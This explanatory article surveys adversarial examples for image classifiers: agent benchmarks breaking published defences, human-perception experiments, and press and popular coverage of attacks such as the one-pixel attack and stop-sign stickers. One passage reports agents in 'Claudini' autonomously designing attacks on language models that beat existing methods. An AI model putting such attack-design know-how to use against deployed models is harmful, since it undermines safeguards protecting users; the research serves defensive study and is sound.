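Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that adaptive attacks "cannot be automated", because each defence needs its own attack. *AutoAdvExBench* tests this claim by asking AI agents (language models that can run code and revise their work) to break published defences without human help. An agent receives the defence's code and 1,000 images, and has to return copies altered within the usual limits. Carlini and colleagues count the defence as broken if its accuracy on the altered copies is less than half its accuracy on the originals. The test covers 51 implementations from research papers and 24 simplified ones from a course on attacking defences.

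In the first results, from March 2025, the best agent on the research code used Claude 3.7 Sonnet and broke 11 of the 51 defences, or 21 percent. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did best on the course exercises, breaking 18 of 24, but broke only 13 percent of the research defences. That July, Carlini and colleagues published a version that included a newer model, Claude Opus 4, which broke 30 percent of the research defences and 79 percent of the exercises. Several agents together broke 37 percent of the research defences and 87 percent of the exercises. These are the latest published scores, and AI models have improved a great deal since.

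The agents' failures are no evidence that the remaining defences work. Carlini and colleagues had the agents work in four steps: get the defence to run on an image, obtain a gradient, take one gradient step, then take many. The best agent of March 2025 completed the first step for 31 of the 51 defences and the second for 22. None of the agents broke any of the 16 defences written for an old version of TensorFlow, a machine-learning library, because they kept calling functions that version doesn't have. When a defence hid its gradient, the agents seldom found a way around this. One agent replaced the missing gradient with the sum of the image's pixels, which gives no useful direction for the attack.

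Agents have since begun to invent attack methods as well. In *Claudini* (2026), agents received a library of existing attacks on language models and a program that scored new ones. They proposed, tested and revised their own versions without human help, and outperformed all of the more than 30 existing methods compared. Although these attacks did not target image classifiers, they make it doubtful that designing strong attacks will continue to require people.

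## Are people fooled by the same images?

Changes designed to mislead image classifiers also influence people, but much more weakly. In experiments, subtle changes usually shift people's answers by only a few percentage points. A separate task is to guess which label a machine gave to an altered or meaningless image. People do better than chance on many images, but mostly when they have few labels to choose from. Ordinary networks are easier to fool than people are. Adversarially trained networks come closer to people, but they still change their answers after smaller alterations than people do.

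### The argument from transfer

In his 2015 article for KDnuggets, Goodfellow called it a myth that nobody knows whether the brain makes similar mistakes. Researchers can't read the brain's "weights", but he reasoned that they don't need to, because adversarial examples transfer from one model to another. If brains made the same mistakes, adversarial examples made for networks would also work as optical illusions for people. Since they don't, he concluded that brains don't make this kind of mistake.

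The argument assumes that any effect on people would be large enough to notice without measuring it. But transfer is often weak even between networks, and nobody would detect a bias of a few percentage points by looking at a few pictures. In *Notes on "Intriguing Properties of Neural Networks", and two other papers (2014)*, the Carnegie Mellon presenter had already suggested an experiment with people recruited through Mechanical Turk, Amazon's marketplace for small online jobs. Several groups later ran such experiments, and Goodfellow himself worked on two of the studies that found an effect.

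### Pictures shown for a fraction of a second

In the first of these, Elsayed and colleagues tried to make the images as likely as possible to fool people too. They altered each photograph to fool ten networks and kept only the images that fooled all ten. They also put a blurring step in front of the networks to imitate the eye, which sees less detail away from the centre of its gaze. The perturbations changed colour values by up to 32 on a scale from 0 to 255, enough for people to notice.

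The 38 participants saw each picture for 63 or 71 milliseconds, followed by ten high-contrast random patterns that interrupted further processing. They then chose between two labels: dog or cat, spider or snake, or broccoli or cabbage. As a control, they also saw pictures to which the perturbation had been added upside down, so that the amount of noise was the same but it no longer matched the picture. Two networks that had not been used to make the images changed their answers on at most 1.5 percent of these controls.

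People made more errors with the real perturbations than with the upside-down ones. Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), who republished the data in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, put the increase at 4 to 9 percentage points. The effect size, Cohen's d, was 0.66, meaning the difference in average error rates was about two thirds of a standard deviation. For dogs and cats, only 22 of 35 people did worse with the real perturbation than with the upside-down one.

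A higher error rate could mean only that the perturbation hid something important in the picture. To test this, Elsayed and colleagues added pictures for which both answers were wrong. For example, someone who had to answer "cat" or "dog" might see an airplane altered to make the networks label it a dog. In all three groups of pictures, people more than half the time chose the label that the perturbation favoured, which would not have happened if it had only made the pictures harder to see.

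With unlimited time, people generally gave the original label. In a later untimed test with cats and dogs, participants mislabelled 13.5 percent of the altered pictures and 8.9 percent of the controls. Veerabadran and colleagues acknowledge that some of the original effect may therefore have come from perturbations covering useful details. Elsayed and colleagues offer two explanations for why more time helps. One is that the brain has many feedback connections that the networks lack, and these may correct the first impression. The other is that people with unlimited time may be just as vulnerable, but to images that such networks can't be used to find.

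### Pairs of pictures without a time limit

Veerabadran and colleagues tested whether much smaller changes, of 2 to 16 on the scale from 0 to 255, could bias people who could look as long as they liked. People given that much time normally answer according to what the picture plainly shows, so the researchers showed two versions of the same picture side by side and asked which looked more like, for example, a cat. If both showed an omelette, the visible content gave no reason to choose either one.

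They ran three main experiments of this kind online, each with between 389 and 396 people. In the first, both pictures showed a cat, but one had been altered to raise the networks' score for "cat" and the other to lower it. People chose the version with the higher score about 3 to 5 percentage points more often than chance, but this may have been because the perturbation sharpened one picture and blurred the other. In the second, one version of an unrelated picture had a perturbation toward "cat", and the other had the same perturbation flipped left to right. The bias was 5 to 7 points, but the two perturbations may not have been equally visible.

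The third experiment dealt with both problems. The researchers altered one version toward one label, such as "cat", and the other toward another, such as "truck". They asked which picture looked more like a cat in some blocks of trials, and more like a truck in others. Someone who always chose the clearer or less distorted picture would show no bias overall. People again favoured the picture altered toward the label in the question, by 5 to 7 points.

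The effect is reliable but small. When no colour value changed by more than 2, people in the third experiment made the predicted choice 52 percent of the time, compared with 85.3 percent for a network that had not been used to make the pictures. People also made few errors when naming what a single picture showed, even with changes of up to 16, so a slight preference between two omelette pictures did not mean that they mistook either for a cat.

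In a further test, 396 people compared pictures altered using two types of network, convolutional networks and the newer transformers. They chose the pictures made with transformers more often, and the effect was large (d = 0.91). The transformers' perturbations tended to follow edges in the picture. Veerabadran and colleagues suggest that people and networks are both sensitive to subtle statistical patterns in natural images. This fits Ilyas and colleagues' argument that perturbations can contain real information about a label, although people give that information far less weight than networks do.

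### Guessing the machine's answer

Zhou and Firestone (2018), in *Humans can decipher adversarial images*, told people that a machine had given surprising answers to some pictures and asked them to guess those answers. The eight experiments involved 1,800 people recruited through Mechanical Turk, who responded at their own pace. Many of the pictures were the evolved "fooling images" of Nguyen and colleagues. In one experiment, people chose the label that fitted best, without having to think about a machine.

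Zhou and Firestone mostly reported the percentage of people who agreed with the machine more often than chance, which was between 80 and 98 percent in most of the experiments. In *What do adversarial images tell us about human vision?* (2020), Dujmović, Malhotra and Bowers used the same data to calculate how often the average person agreed with the machine.

| Pictures | Choice | Average agreement | Chance |
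|---|---|---|---|
| Evolved patterns | Machine's label or a random one | 74.2% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | Machine's first or second choice | 61.6% | 50% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, guessing the machine's answer | 10.1% | 2.1% |
| Evolved patterns | 48 labels, "What is this?" | 10.0% | 2.1% |
| Evolved static | Which of eight pictures fits a label | 29.0% | 12.5% |
| Altered handwritten digits | Nine other digits | 16.0% | 11.1% |
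| Photographs with an altered corner | Machine's label or a random one | 73.5% | 50% |
| Computer-rendered objects | Machine's label or a random one | 59.6% | 50% |

The difference between the two measures is greatest with 48 labels. Zhou and Firestone counted a person as agreeing with the machine if they matched it on at least two of the 48 pictures, and also counted half of the people who matched it on exactly one. Dujmović and colleagues calculated that about 45 percent of blindfolded people would agree with the machine by this measure. None of the 335 people in the two experiments with 48 labels matched the machine on at least half of the pictures. Agreement also varied greatly between pictures. One plainly looked like a chain-link fence, but agreement on 21 of the 48 was at or below chance in the reanalysis.

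Dujmović and colleagues then ran five experiments. In the first, 200 people saw ten evolved patterns with four labels each. When the three wrong labels were random, people chose the network's label 49.8 percent of the time, against 25 percent by chance. Others saw wrong labels chosen because they shared some obvious feature with the picture, and agreement fell to 28.5 percent. For a glowing orange curve that the network labeled a volcano, the alternatives were a lighter, a missile and a table lamp. These alternatives made the test demanding, but the network had selected its label from a thousand, including those three, with more than 99 percent confidence.

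Another experiment used different evolved pictures for the same labels. People agreed with the network well above chance on the pictures that others had judged most like the named object, and below chance on those judged least like it, although the network was equally confident about both. When Dujmović and colleagues made pictures of static by following a network's gradient, people agreed with the network only at chance level, and agreement was not significantly higher for any single picture.

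Zhou and Firestone had doubted that anyone could see a gibbon in the altered panda, even when given only two choices. But they conjectured that people will tend to see a resemblance to the machine's label if the noise is visible and the image fools many accurate networks. In their last experiment, Dujmović and colleagues used 20 pictures that ten networks nearly always gave the same confident label. People picked that label more often than chance when the alternatives were random, but less often than chance when the alternatives were similar to it. Resemblance to the machine's label therefore helps people rule out unlikely answers, but often isn't enough for them to identify the right one.

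People can also choose the machine's label without being fooled. Zhou and Firestone point out that a cloud can look like a dog without anyone thinking it is one. A network that must return a label can't indicate whether an image shows a dog or only something that looks like one.

Borji (2026), in *A New Kind of Adversarial Example*, tested the opposite case, in which a network still labels a picture correctly after changes so large that people should no longer recognise it. On small colour photographs, the attacked network kept every label, while a second network, standing in for human viewers, recognised only 48.5 percent of the altered pictures. A pilot test with five people also found a gap between people and the attacked network, but such a small group gives only a rough indication of how large the gap is.

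### Using robust networks to change people's answers

The strongest effects on people come from pictures made with adversarially trained networks. In *Robustified ANNs Reveal Wormholes Between Human Category Percepts*, Gaziv, Lee and DiCarlo (2023) altered pictures using either an ordinary network or an adversarially trained one of the same design, limiting each change to an L2 norm of at most 30. They showed the pictures for 200 milliseconds to people on Mechanical Turk, who then chose one of nine animal categories.

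Perturbations from the ordinary network had almost no effect on people. When the perturbations came from the robust network, about 90 percent of answers no longer named the original animal, after a correction for careless responses. When the researchers targeted a particular wrong animal, people chose it about 60 percent of the time, compared with about 11 percent by chance. Blending in part of a real picture of the target animal, within the same limit, had no such effect.

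These changes are much larger than those in the panda. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, as is usual for these networks, an L2 norm of 30 changes a typical pixel value by about 20 on the scale from 0 to 255. That is ten times the smallest limit that Veerabadran and colleagues used. Random noise of the same overall size leaves people's answers unchanged, so the pattern matters, but the pattern can also add visible features of the new animal. Viewing times between 100 and 800 milliseconds made little difference. People may therefore have correctly reported what the altered picture now resembled, so it is debatable whether they were fooled.

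Even so, people were harder to influence than the network. Perturbations about half as large were enough to make a second robust network of the same type change its answers as often as people did.

*Fooling the primate brain with minimal, targeted image manipulation* (2020) altered human faces to look like monkey faces, and monkey faces to look like human ones. The altered images misled people and changed the responses of face-selective neurons in macaques. Veerabadran and colleagues note that the changes to the images were not subtle. *L-WISE* (2024) instead uses robust networks to strengthen the features of an image's correct category, to help people learn to recognise it.

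### Where people and robust networks disagree

*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) tested whether robust networks divide images into categories much as people do, using pictures on which two such networks disagreed. A program searched for inputs to an image generator that would produce a picture that one network labelled, for example, "lion" and the other "race car". The researchers made 1,008 such pictures with four networks. Sixty people chose between the two labels with no time limit, and ten people judged each picture.

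Each network agreed with people on between 48.6 and 51.3 percent of the pictures designed to make it disagree with another network. These figures had to average about 50 percent, because anyone who agreed with one network disagreed with the other. But one network could have matched people much better than the others, and none did. In a simulation where people's choices followed one network's predictions, that network scored at least 85.5 percent. The majority answer of the other viewers predicted a person's choice at least 85 percent of the time, so guessing does not explain the disagreement between people and the networks.

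Reznik and colleagues also tested 17 other robust networks that had not been used to make the pictures. On average, these networks agreed with an individual person 67.3 percent of the time, while two people agreed with each other 81.3 percent of the time. Networks with higher robust accuracy did not agree with people significantly more often.

These results are compatible with those of Gaziv and colleagues. Adversarial training makes a network's answers stable for images close to natural photographs, but does not directly constrain its answers for images farther away, which the image generator could produce. A robust network can therefore use some of the same features as people and still put the boundary between two categories in a different place.

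These experiments don't rule out that people have adversarial examples of their own. Elsayed's and Veerabadran's groups had to use networks as substitutes for the viewer, because nobody can compute the gradient of a person's answer. Reznik and colleagues mention the suggestion that each person's visual system may have its own weak spots, which would stay hidden unless someone could design images for that person.

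## How did the press report the findings?

News reports mostly described the altered pictures correctly, but many headlines presented tests of small research classifiers as failures of self-driving cars or of Google's products. The first reports appeared in 2014 on websites for programmers, and by late 2017 the BBC, Fortune and the Guardian were covering the subject. Researchers and their universities contributed to the exaggeration, and readers posted some of the sharpest corrections.

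### A flaw in every network

The paper by Szegedy and colleagues had been online for five months when the technology press reported on it. On 27 May 2014, I Programmer, a website for software developers, called the paper perhaps the biggest news about neural networks since backpropagation, the method for computing a deep network's gradients. The same day, *The Flaw Lurking In Every Deep Neural Net* (mikejuk, 2014) summarised the article on Slashdot, where readers submit and discuss technology news.

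mikejuk quoted the paper accurately on its main result, then asked what would happen if a self-driving car's network mistook a pedestrian for clear road. The paper had no experiments on driving. mikejuk also wrote that a large fraction of the images fooled networks trained on different data. In the paper's own test of this, the figure was between 5 and 8 percent, unless Szegedy and colleagues enlarged the perturbations until people could plainly see them.

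One reader who replied to mikejuk objected that the networks had judged single still images, whereas a car's camera supplies a stream of frames, so a mistake would last only milliseconds. Lu's group made the same argument in 2017, and other researchers then answered it with attacks designed to keep working when the view changed. Two readers said that Google's self-driving cars didn't use neural networks, which would have made the pedestrian example hypothetical.

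Many readers compared the result to optical illusions. One replied that people do misjudge shapes on a stormy night, but they don't recognise one child and then mistake a similar-looking child for a washing machine. One reader brought up learning theory, whose mathematical guarantee that a program will do well on new data assumes that the new data come from the same source as the training data. An attacker who chooses the test images breaks that assumption.

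In June 2014, Ran Bi, a master's student at New York University, went further in the KDnuggets article *Does Deep Learning Have Deep Flaws?*. She wrote that the result suggested flaws in all neural networks, "including possibly a human brain", and asked readers whether that wasn't scary, although Szegedy and colleagues hadn't tested people. She also took their finding about single units to mean that networks can correctly classify randomly distorted pictures, but it was about random combinations of a network's units, not distorted pictures.

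### Stripes, static and a complaint

The fooling images of December 2014 brought a second wave of reports. Slashdot's *Research Highlights How AI Sees* said that deep networks classify television static as a school bus with 99.99 percent confidence, though AlexNet's confidence on static was typically much lower. Anh Nguyen probably wrote the item himself, since it was submitted under the name anguyen8, which also appears in his e-mail address in the paper by Nguyen and colleagues.

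Wired's report, which Slate also ran as *State-of-the-Art Artificial Intelligence Can’t Tell What’s in These Simple Pictures* (2015), began with a pattern of black and yellow bars that a network classified as a school bus with more than 99 percent confidence. The label was less arbitrary than it looked, because American school buses are also black and yellow. The pictures showed no objects, although Slate's headline suggests that they contained something simple that the network had missed.

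Zachary Lipton, a doctoral student at the University of California, San Diego, wrote in KDnuggets' *(Deep Learning's Deep Flaws)'s Deep Flaws* that the press had sensationalised the results and that blog posts and a YouTube video had sometimes distorted them. He mainly objected that nearly all machine-learning methods have the same weakness. An attacker can fool a simple classifier with thousands of inputs by pushing only one input to an extreme value. A decision tree sorts examples by a series of questions, and changing a single answer near the end can be enough to fool it.

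Lipton found the fooling images even less surprising. Recognisable pictures are a tiny fraction of all possible pictures, which leaves an enormous number of meaningless ones to search for one that gets a high score. He thought the results shocked only people who expected networks to see as humans do, and he blamed that expectation on earlier hype about deep learning.

The earlier attacks on spam filters and linear digit classifiers support his main point. He was less convincing when he argued that an attacker needs access to the model. His example was a spammer who can see which messages Google's filter blocks but can't inspect the filter. Lowd and Meek had shown in 2005 that such a spammer can succeed by sending test messages. Goodfellow and Karpathy also published corrections to popular accounts in 2015.

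### A stop sign and many imagined cars

In April 2017, the press described the best-known danger of adversarial examples, a self-driving car misreading a stop sign. Eykholt's group posted its stop-sign paper, which reported the best-known experiment, three months later. The BBC article by Aviva Rutkin that Low (2017) reposted in *The Tiny Changes That Can Cause AI To Fail* opens with a self-driving car coming to a stop sign in 2022. In *Tiny Changes Can Cause An AI To Fail*, a Slashdot user, Luthair, quoted the article's claim that a sticker is enough to make the car see something completely different.

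When the paper came out, Autoblog (2017) gave a fairly careful account on 4 August. It included the success rates for each kind of sticker and explained that attackers would have to know or approximate the car's algorithm. It also described a test on a right-turn sign with grey stickers over the arrow. The classifier took it for a stop sign in two cases out of three, and otherwise for a sign announcing an added lane.

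Other outlets wrote as if the experiment had involved self-driving cars. Edelstein, in *Researchers Fool Self-Driving Cars With Stickers on Street Signs*, wrote that the researchers had examined the programs that cars use to identify objects. Global News' *Altered stop signs fool self-driving cars* described a pattern that had confused the cameras such cars use. TechRadar also extended the result to cars in its headline, *Driverless cars can be tricked with simple stickers on road signs*. According to Data Science Central's *Robust Attacks on Machine Learning Models*, the stickers had fooled typical AI software "such as built into a Tesla S".

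None of this had happened. Eykholt and colleagues had tested only classifiers they had trained themselves. Edelstein did, however, relay two good reasons for doubt. A car could check a sign against its maps, since a 65-mile-an-hour limit makes no sense on a city street, and it could compare the camera's reading with those from other sensors.

Morris (2017), in *Researchers Show How Simple Stickers Could Trick Self-Driving Cars*, published in Fortune on 2 September, showed that a short news report could include the caveats. He explained that the researchers had not used a commercial driving system and had trained their own network on a library of sign images. He also quoted their FAQ, which any reporter could have consulted and which stated that the attack "would most likely not work as-is on existing self-driving cars".

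One reader of Slashdot's *You Can Trick Self-Driving Cars By Defacing Street Signs* skimmed the paper and objected to the headline in a comment titled "Misleading title". The reader noted that the test had used a general-purpose software library, that the researchers had shrunk their training images to 32 by 32 pixels, and that the classifier was only 91 percent accurate before any attack. The reader still thought the paper was worthwhile as a demonstration of a theoretical concern.

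Other readers of the Slashdot item wondered how any program could mistake a red octagon for a white rectangle. The question was reasonable, and the news summary didn't help them answer it. People recognise a stop sign by its shape and colour, but a classifier's training doesn't force it to give those features the same importance that people do.

### One pixel out of 1,024

In October 2017, three researchers at Kyushu University in Japan posted the attack that produced the most striking headlines. *One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (Su, Vargas and Sakurai, 2017) changed only one pixel of a picture. The attack limited the number of pixels changed (the L0 norm) but not how much that pixel could change.

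Su and colleagues described each possible choice of pixel and colour with five numbers, two for the position and three for the amounts of red, green and blue. Their program started with 400 random choices and tried each one on the picture. It then made 400 new ones, each by combining three existing choices, and kept a new choice only if it worked better than the one it was competing with. It repeated this for up to 100 rounds. The method, called differential evolution, needs the network's confidences but no gradients.

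For the main test, the researchers trained three networks of common designs to sort small colour pictures into the ten CIFAR-10 categories. They ran the search nine times on each picture, once for each wrong label, and counted a success if any search worked. The abstract of the first version, quoted in the blog post *One-Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks* (2017), gave a success rate of 73.8 percent on the test images. A later version gave a rate of about 68 percent and added a stricter test.

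| Network | Accuracy without attack | Labels changed, noisy pictures | Labels changed, standard pictures |
|---|---|---|---|
| All-convolutional | 86.9% | 68.7% | 22.6% |
| Network in Network | 87.7% | 72.9% | 35.2% |
| VGG16 | 85.5% | 63.5% | 31.4% |

The noisy pictures came from a version of the collection on Kaggle, a site for machine-learning contests. Someone had blurred, rotated or clipped some of them, or added a few bad pixels. Su and colleagues also included pictures that the network had already labelled wrongly, and counted any change from the network's first answer as a success. When they used standard pictures, and only those the network had labelled correctly, the success rate was at most half as high.

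Each picture was 32 pixels square, so one pixel made up 1/1,024 of it. The same share of a 12-megapixel photograph would be almost 12,000 pixels. The chosen pixel was also easy to see, because each of its colour values changed by an average of 123 to 145 on a scale from 0 to 255. Random guessing changed the label of 49.7 percent of the noisy pictures for the all-convolutional network but only 15.6 percent for VGG16. Many of those pictures must therefore have been close to a boundary between labels.

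Su and colleagues also attacked AlexNet using larger pictures, 150 ImageNet photographs resized to 227 pixels square. Changing one pixel changed the label of 16 percent of them, but AlexNet's average confidence in the new label was only 22.9 percent. In this set-up, AlexNet labelled just 57 percent of unaltered pictures correctly. The researchers did not lengthen the search for the larger pictures, although there were 50 times as many positions to try, so a longer search might have changed more labels.

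"One Pixel Attack for Fooling Deep Neural Networks" showed that a network can fail without many small changes adding up, and suggested that this weakens the linear account of 2014. But a large change to one pixel is a different kind of perturbation from a tiny change to all of them, and the linear account may still explain the panda example.

In early November, the BBC's *AI image recognition fooled by single pixel change* reported that changing one pixel had fooled "widely used" image-recognition systems on about 74 percent of the test images. The figure was correct for the first version of the paper, and the network designs were common. However, the article did not mention the size of the pictures, so a reader will probably imagine an ordinary photograph. It did quote Athalye as saying that nobody had yet seen a malicious attack in real life. According to the blog Decoherency (2017), the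 line under the headline on the BBC's main news page was about a school bus that became an ostrich. That famous example comes from the 2013 paper, which spread the change over the whole picture.

The story changed further as other sites retold it. Sydney Business Insights, citing the BBC, wrote that the AI had misidentified the object "in every instance tested". Lifeboat Foundation's *How Do You Turn a Dog into a Car?*, a repost of another news item, did give the size as a "1,024-pixel image", but readers could easily mistake this for the picture's width, since people more often see such a number as a width than as a total pixel count.

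By April 2018 a YouTube video was promoting the one-pixel attack as astonishing. Hackaday's *One Pixel Attack Fools Neural Networks* (2018) replied that the pictures were tiny and the networks poor, with an accuracy of around 68 percent. The pictures were tiny, but the three main networks were 85 to 88 percent accurate. Hackaday had apparently mistaken the attack's success rate for the networks' accuracy. It also suspected that the networks had been unsure of many pictures before they were altered, which was reasonable because the attack did much worse on the standard pictures.

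### A turtle, a toaster and the human brain

The 3D-printed turtle made the news in the same weeks as the single-pixel research, and Gizmodo confused the two. Gizmodo Australia still has the original story, which says that Japanese researchers got a program to label a 3D-printed turtle a rifle and "did it by changing a single pixel". It also credits a photograph of the turtle to Kyushu University. The American site later corrected its version, *MIT Researchers Trick AI Into Thinking 3D-Printed Turtle Is a Rifle*, and apologised for attributing the research to the wrong people. The original story also got the method wrong, because the MIT group had altered the colours over the turtle's surface.

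Gizmodo also explained object recognition as matching an image's pixels to an internal blueprint of the object. Edelstein had similarly written that most self-driving systems compare what the camera sees with stored images. Classifiers store weights, not pictures, and the blueprint explanation gives readers no way to understand why a classifier would mistake a turtle with a slightly odd shell for a rifle.

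LabSix, the group that made the turtle, lists 24 news items about it, and eight have Google in the headline. In Fortune, Vanian (2017) wrote in *Why Google’s Artificial Intelligence Confused a Turtle for a Rifle* that the researchers had tricked Google's software for recognising objects. This was true in a narrow sense, because Google had developed the classifier, Inception v3. But Athalye and colleagues describe it as a standard ImageNet classifier, and they attacked a copy whose weights they knew, not a service that Google's customers used. The Independent's article, *'Vulnerable' AI tricked into thinking a turtle is a rifle*, named the classifier, so readers could look it up. The headlines about Google fit the group's next paper better, because it included an attack on Google's commercial image-recognition service.

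The university had encouraged the dramatic reading. MIT CSAIL's *Fooling neural networks w/3D-printed objects*, an announcement from the researchers' laboratory, opens with a scenario in which a terrorist alters a bomb to get it past airport security. It then states that the network classified the turtle as a rifle and the baseball as an espresso "no matter what angle" it viewed them from, though the measured rates were 82 and 59 percent. Further down, the announcement acknowledges that 3D printing is slow and expensive, that airport scanners use X-rays, and that there was no evidence that anyone was doing this. Several reporters wrote about weapons without mentioning these obstacles. Gizmodo, for example, asked whether the method could disguise weapons as turtles.

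Reports on the toaster patch described the experiment more accurately, perhaps because its designers had never claimed it was hard to see. The BBC's *Psychedelic toasters fool image recognition tech* reported in January 2018 that the patch worked consistently when it filled at least a tenth of the scene, and that a photograph of a real toaster worked much less well. However, it wrongly described the patch as a pattern drawn from hundreds of photographs of toasters. A caption in Scientific American's *How to Hack an Intelligent Machine* attributes the mistake about the banana to Google's image-recognition system. The researchers worked at Google, but the classifier in that demonstration was VGG16, from the University of Oxford.

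In March 2018, MIT Technology Review returned to a question that Slashdot's readers had argued over in 2014, under the headline *Human brains can be hacked like computers with adversarial examples* (2018). It was based on an experiment in which Elsayed and colleagues raised people's error rates by a few percentage points with pictures shown for a fraction of a second. "Hacked like computers" is a poor description of such a small effect.

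### The long features

Later magazine features were longer and used some of the space to explain causes. Douglas Heaven wrote one for the journal Nature in October 2019, which Portside reprinted as *Why Deep-Learning AIs Are so Easy to Fool*. Heaven opens with a self-driving car that speeds through a junction because of four small rectangles stuck to a stop sign, then acknowledges in the next paragraph that no such accident has happened. The BBC had used an imagined ride in the same way two and a half years earlier, but Heaven could now base the stickers on a real experiment.

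Heaven also described altered images as one of several kinds of failure. Good classifiers could misidentify an object when it was rotated, and they also failed on some unaltered photographs, such as one of a mushroom that a program took for a pretzel. A program trained to play Atari games lost after researchers changed one or two pixels on the screen. Heaven and most of the researchers he interviewed attributed these failures to networks recognising patterns without understanding the world. Yoshua Bengio told him that everyone who worked with such systems expected stupid mistakes, but not of this type.

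Two technical descriptions in the Portside reprint are wrong. Heaven wrote that Szegedy's group had fooled a network by altering "a few pixels", which describes Su's attack better than theirs. He also described adversarial training as a contest in which a second network tries to mislead the first, but the usual method computes the attack from the gradient of the network being trained. He explained the cause better, writing that a network may find patches of colour or texture as useful for recognising an aircraft as its wings. This is close to the argument of Ilyas and colleagues. Ilyas made that argument himself in a feature in Communications of the ACM, the magazine of a society for computer scientists.

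*Hidden Messages Fool AI*, an earlier feature in the same magazine, Communications of the ACM, told its professional readers that recent tests had shown "autonomous vehicles could be made to ignore stop signs". If this refers to the sticker experiment, it repeats the error of the 2017 headlines.

Researchers have also continued to link small sign classifiers to cars. *Adversarial Universal Stickers* (2025) tests attacks on LISA-CNN, a classifier for American road signs of the kind that Eykholt's group used. The model has three convolutional layers and one further layer. The paper calls it the most common model for recognising traffic signs and describes models trained on those sign images as well suited to self-driving vehicles. The researchers tested no other model, although they expected their ideas to apply equally to others.

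## How good are the popular explanations?

Most popular explanations correctly describe what happens when a classifier mislabels an altered picture, but are less reliable about why. Many call the perturbation "noise", although random noise of the same size has almost no effect. Several books use the pictures to argue that networks don't understand what they classify, but the pictures alone don't support that conclusion. The best accounts for general readers are blog posts by researchers, but even these contain claims that later experiments overturned.

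### The three-picture sum

The usual illustration is a row of three pictures: the panda, the perturbation and the altered panda. In his 2015 article for KDnuggets, Goodfellow put a plus sign and an equals sign between them. This shows clearly that the attack adds one list of pixel values to another, and that the result looks just like the original. But the middle picture is misleading, because its caption calls it a "tiny adversarial perturbation" when the perturbation shown has been greatly magnified.

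The word "noise" causes more confusion. According to TechTalks' *What is adversarial machine learning?* (2020), researchers added "a layer of noise" to the panda. The attacker uses the network's gradient to calculate whether to raise or lower each value, though the result looks like noise to a person. TechTalks also calls making adversarial examples a "trial-and-error process", which fits evolutionary searches such as the one-pixel attack, but Goodfellow and his co-authors needed only one gradient calculation for the panda. The article's sample confidences of 90 percent for panda, 50 percent for gibbon and 15 percent for black bear are impossible under the usual softmax formula, which makes a network's confidences add up to 100 percent.

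Calling the change noise also suggests that a filter could remove it. In SciLogs' *5 Ways to Troll Your Neural Network*, the computer scientist John Hopcroft tells an audience not to worry, arguing that an altered pixel no longer fits its neighbours, so filtering the picture restores the right label. This can work if the attacker doesn't know about the filter. But in 2018 Athalye, Carlini and Wagner designed attacks that took such processing into account, and the accuracy of networks that relied on it fell to zero.

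François Chollet, who created the programming library Keras, gives a more technical account in *The limitations of deep learning*, a 2017 Keras Blog post adapted from his textbook. He explains that adding a "gibbon" gradient to a picture of a panda makes a network classify the panda as a gibbon. This is how a targeted attack works, but the famous panda example was made with an untargeted one.

Popular Science repeated Goodfellow's comparison of a neural network to a scatter plot. Each point is a pixel, the network draws a line of best fit through the points, and an attacker moves a few points to change the line. This is almost backwards, because training sets a classifier's boundaries and the attack doesn't move them. In a more accurate plot, each point would be a whole image, and the attacker would push one point across a fixed line. The school bus attack that the magazine was explaining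 also changed pixels across the whole picture, rather than just a few.

### Tutorials and the linear classifier

Tutorials with code avoid some of these mistakes, because the reader has to run the calculation. Willison (2017), in *How Adversarial Attacks Work*, recommended one that used PyTorch, a machine-learning library, to get a sports car labelled as a toaster and Sylvester Stallone as Keanu Reeves. Goodfellow and Papernot developed CleverHans, a free library of attacks with a tutorial on adversarial training. Students in Stanford's computer-vision course could fool a network as part of an assignment. But such exercises usually give readers a complete copy of the network, so they learn little about how hard it is to attack one they can't inspect.

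Karpathy wrote *Breaking Linear Classifiers on ImageNet* partly because the results had confused laypeople. He mainly argued that the weakness is not specific to images, convolutional networks (then the standard design for image classifiers) or deep learning. To show this, he attacked a linear classifier, which has no hidden layers.

He trained several versions with different amounts of regularization. The version fooled by unnoticeable changes had very little. The most strongly regularized one had smooth weights and was harder to fool, because the pictures had to be changed noticeably. But it labelled only 1.6 percent of ordinary pictures correctly, compared with 3.0 percent for his best version. Guessing would get 0.1 percent right, so all the versions had learned a little.

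The experiment proves that an attack doesn't need a deep network, but not that accurate deep networks fail for the same reason. Karpathy said it was unclear whether his finding about regularization would carry over to them. He tested only pictures, and extended the conclusion to speech recognition by argument. The attacks on spam filters and PDF detectors support extending it to other kinds of data. So does an experiment described in Popular Science, in which Carlini and others played garbled sounds that Siri and Google Now accepted as commands more than 90 percent of the time. Those sounds resemble the fooling images more than the panda, because people heard only noise. OpenAI gives another example, in which a change too subtle for people to notice made a program playing Pong move its paddle the wrong way.

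Karpathy also predicted that methods without a gradient, such as random forests (which combine many decision trees), would not be safe, though he hadn't seen anyone confirm it. The following year Papernot, McDaniel and Goodfellow successfully attacked a decision tree.

### What the books argue

According to Peter Kassan's review in Skeptic, the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell's *Artificial Intelligence: A Guide for Thinking Humans* (2019) shows the school bus classified as an "ostrich" and the static and patterns from 2014, and concludes that image classifiers aren't learning what we think they are. Kassan hadn't known about such pictures despite his long career in software. He thought few people outside AI knew about them, even after five years of news reports.

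Mitchell also describes a graduate student who trained a network to recognise photographs containing animals. According to The Christian Science Monitor's *Fears about robot overlords are (perhaps) premature*, he found that it was classifying pictures with blurry backgrounds as animal pictures, because the nature photographs in its training data typically had blurry backgrounds. Such a network can misclassify a photograph that nobody has altered.

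Popular Science and Goodfellow both compare this kind of learning to Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic in the early 1900s but was reading people's reactions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) traces many failures of deep learning to such shortcuts, points to similar problems in animal psychology and education, and suggests that all learning systems may take shortcuts. The horse is a good comparison for the blurry backgrounds but a weaker one for the panda, because people's reactions have nothing to do with arithmetic, while Ilyas and colleagues found that some perturbations contain real information about what a photograph shows.

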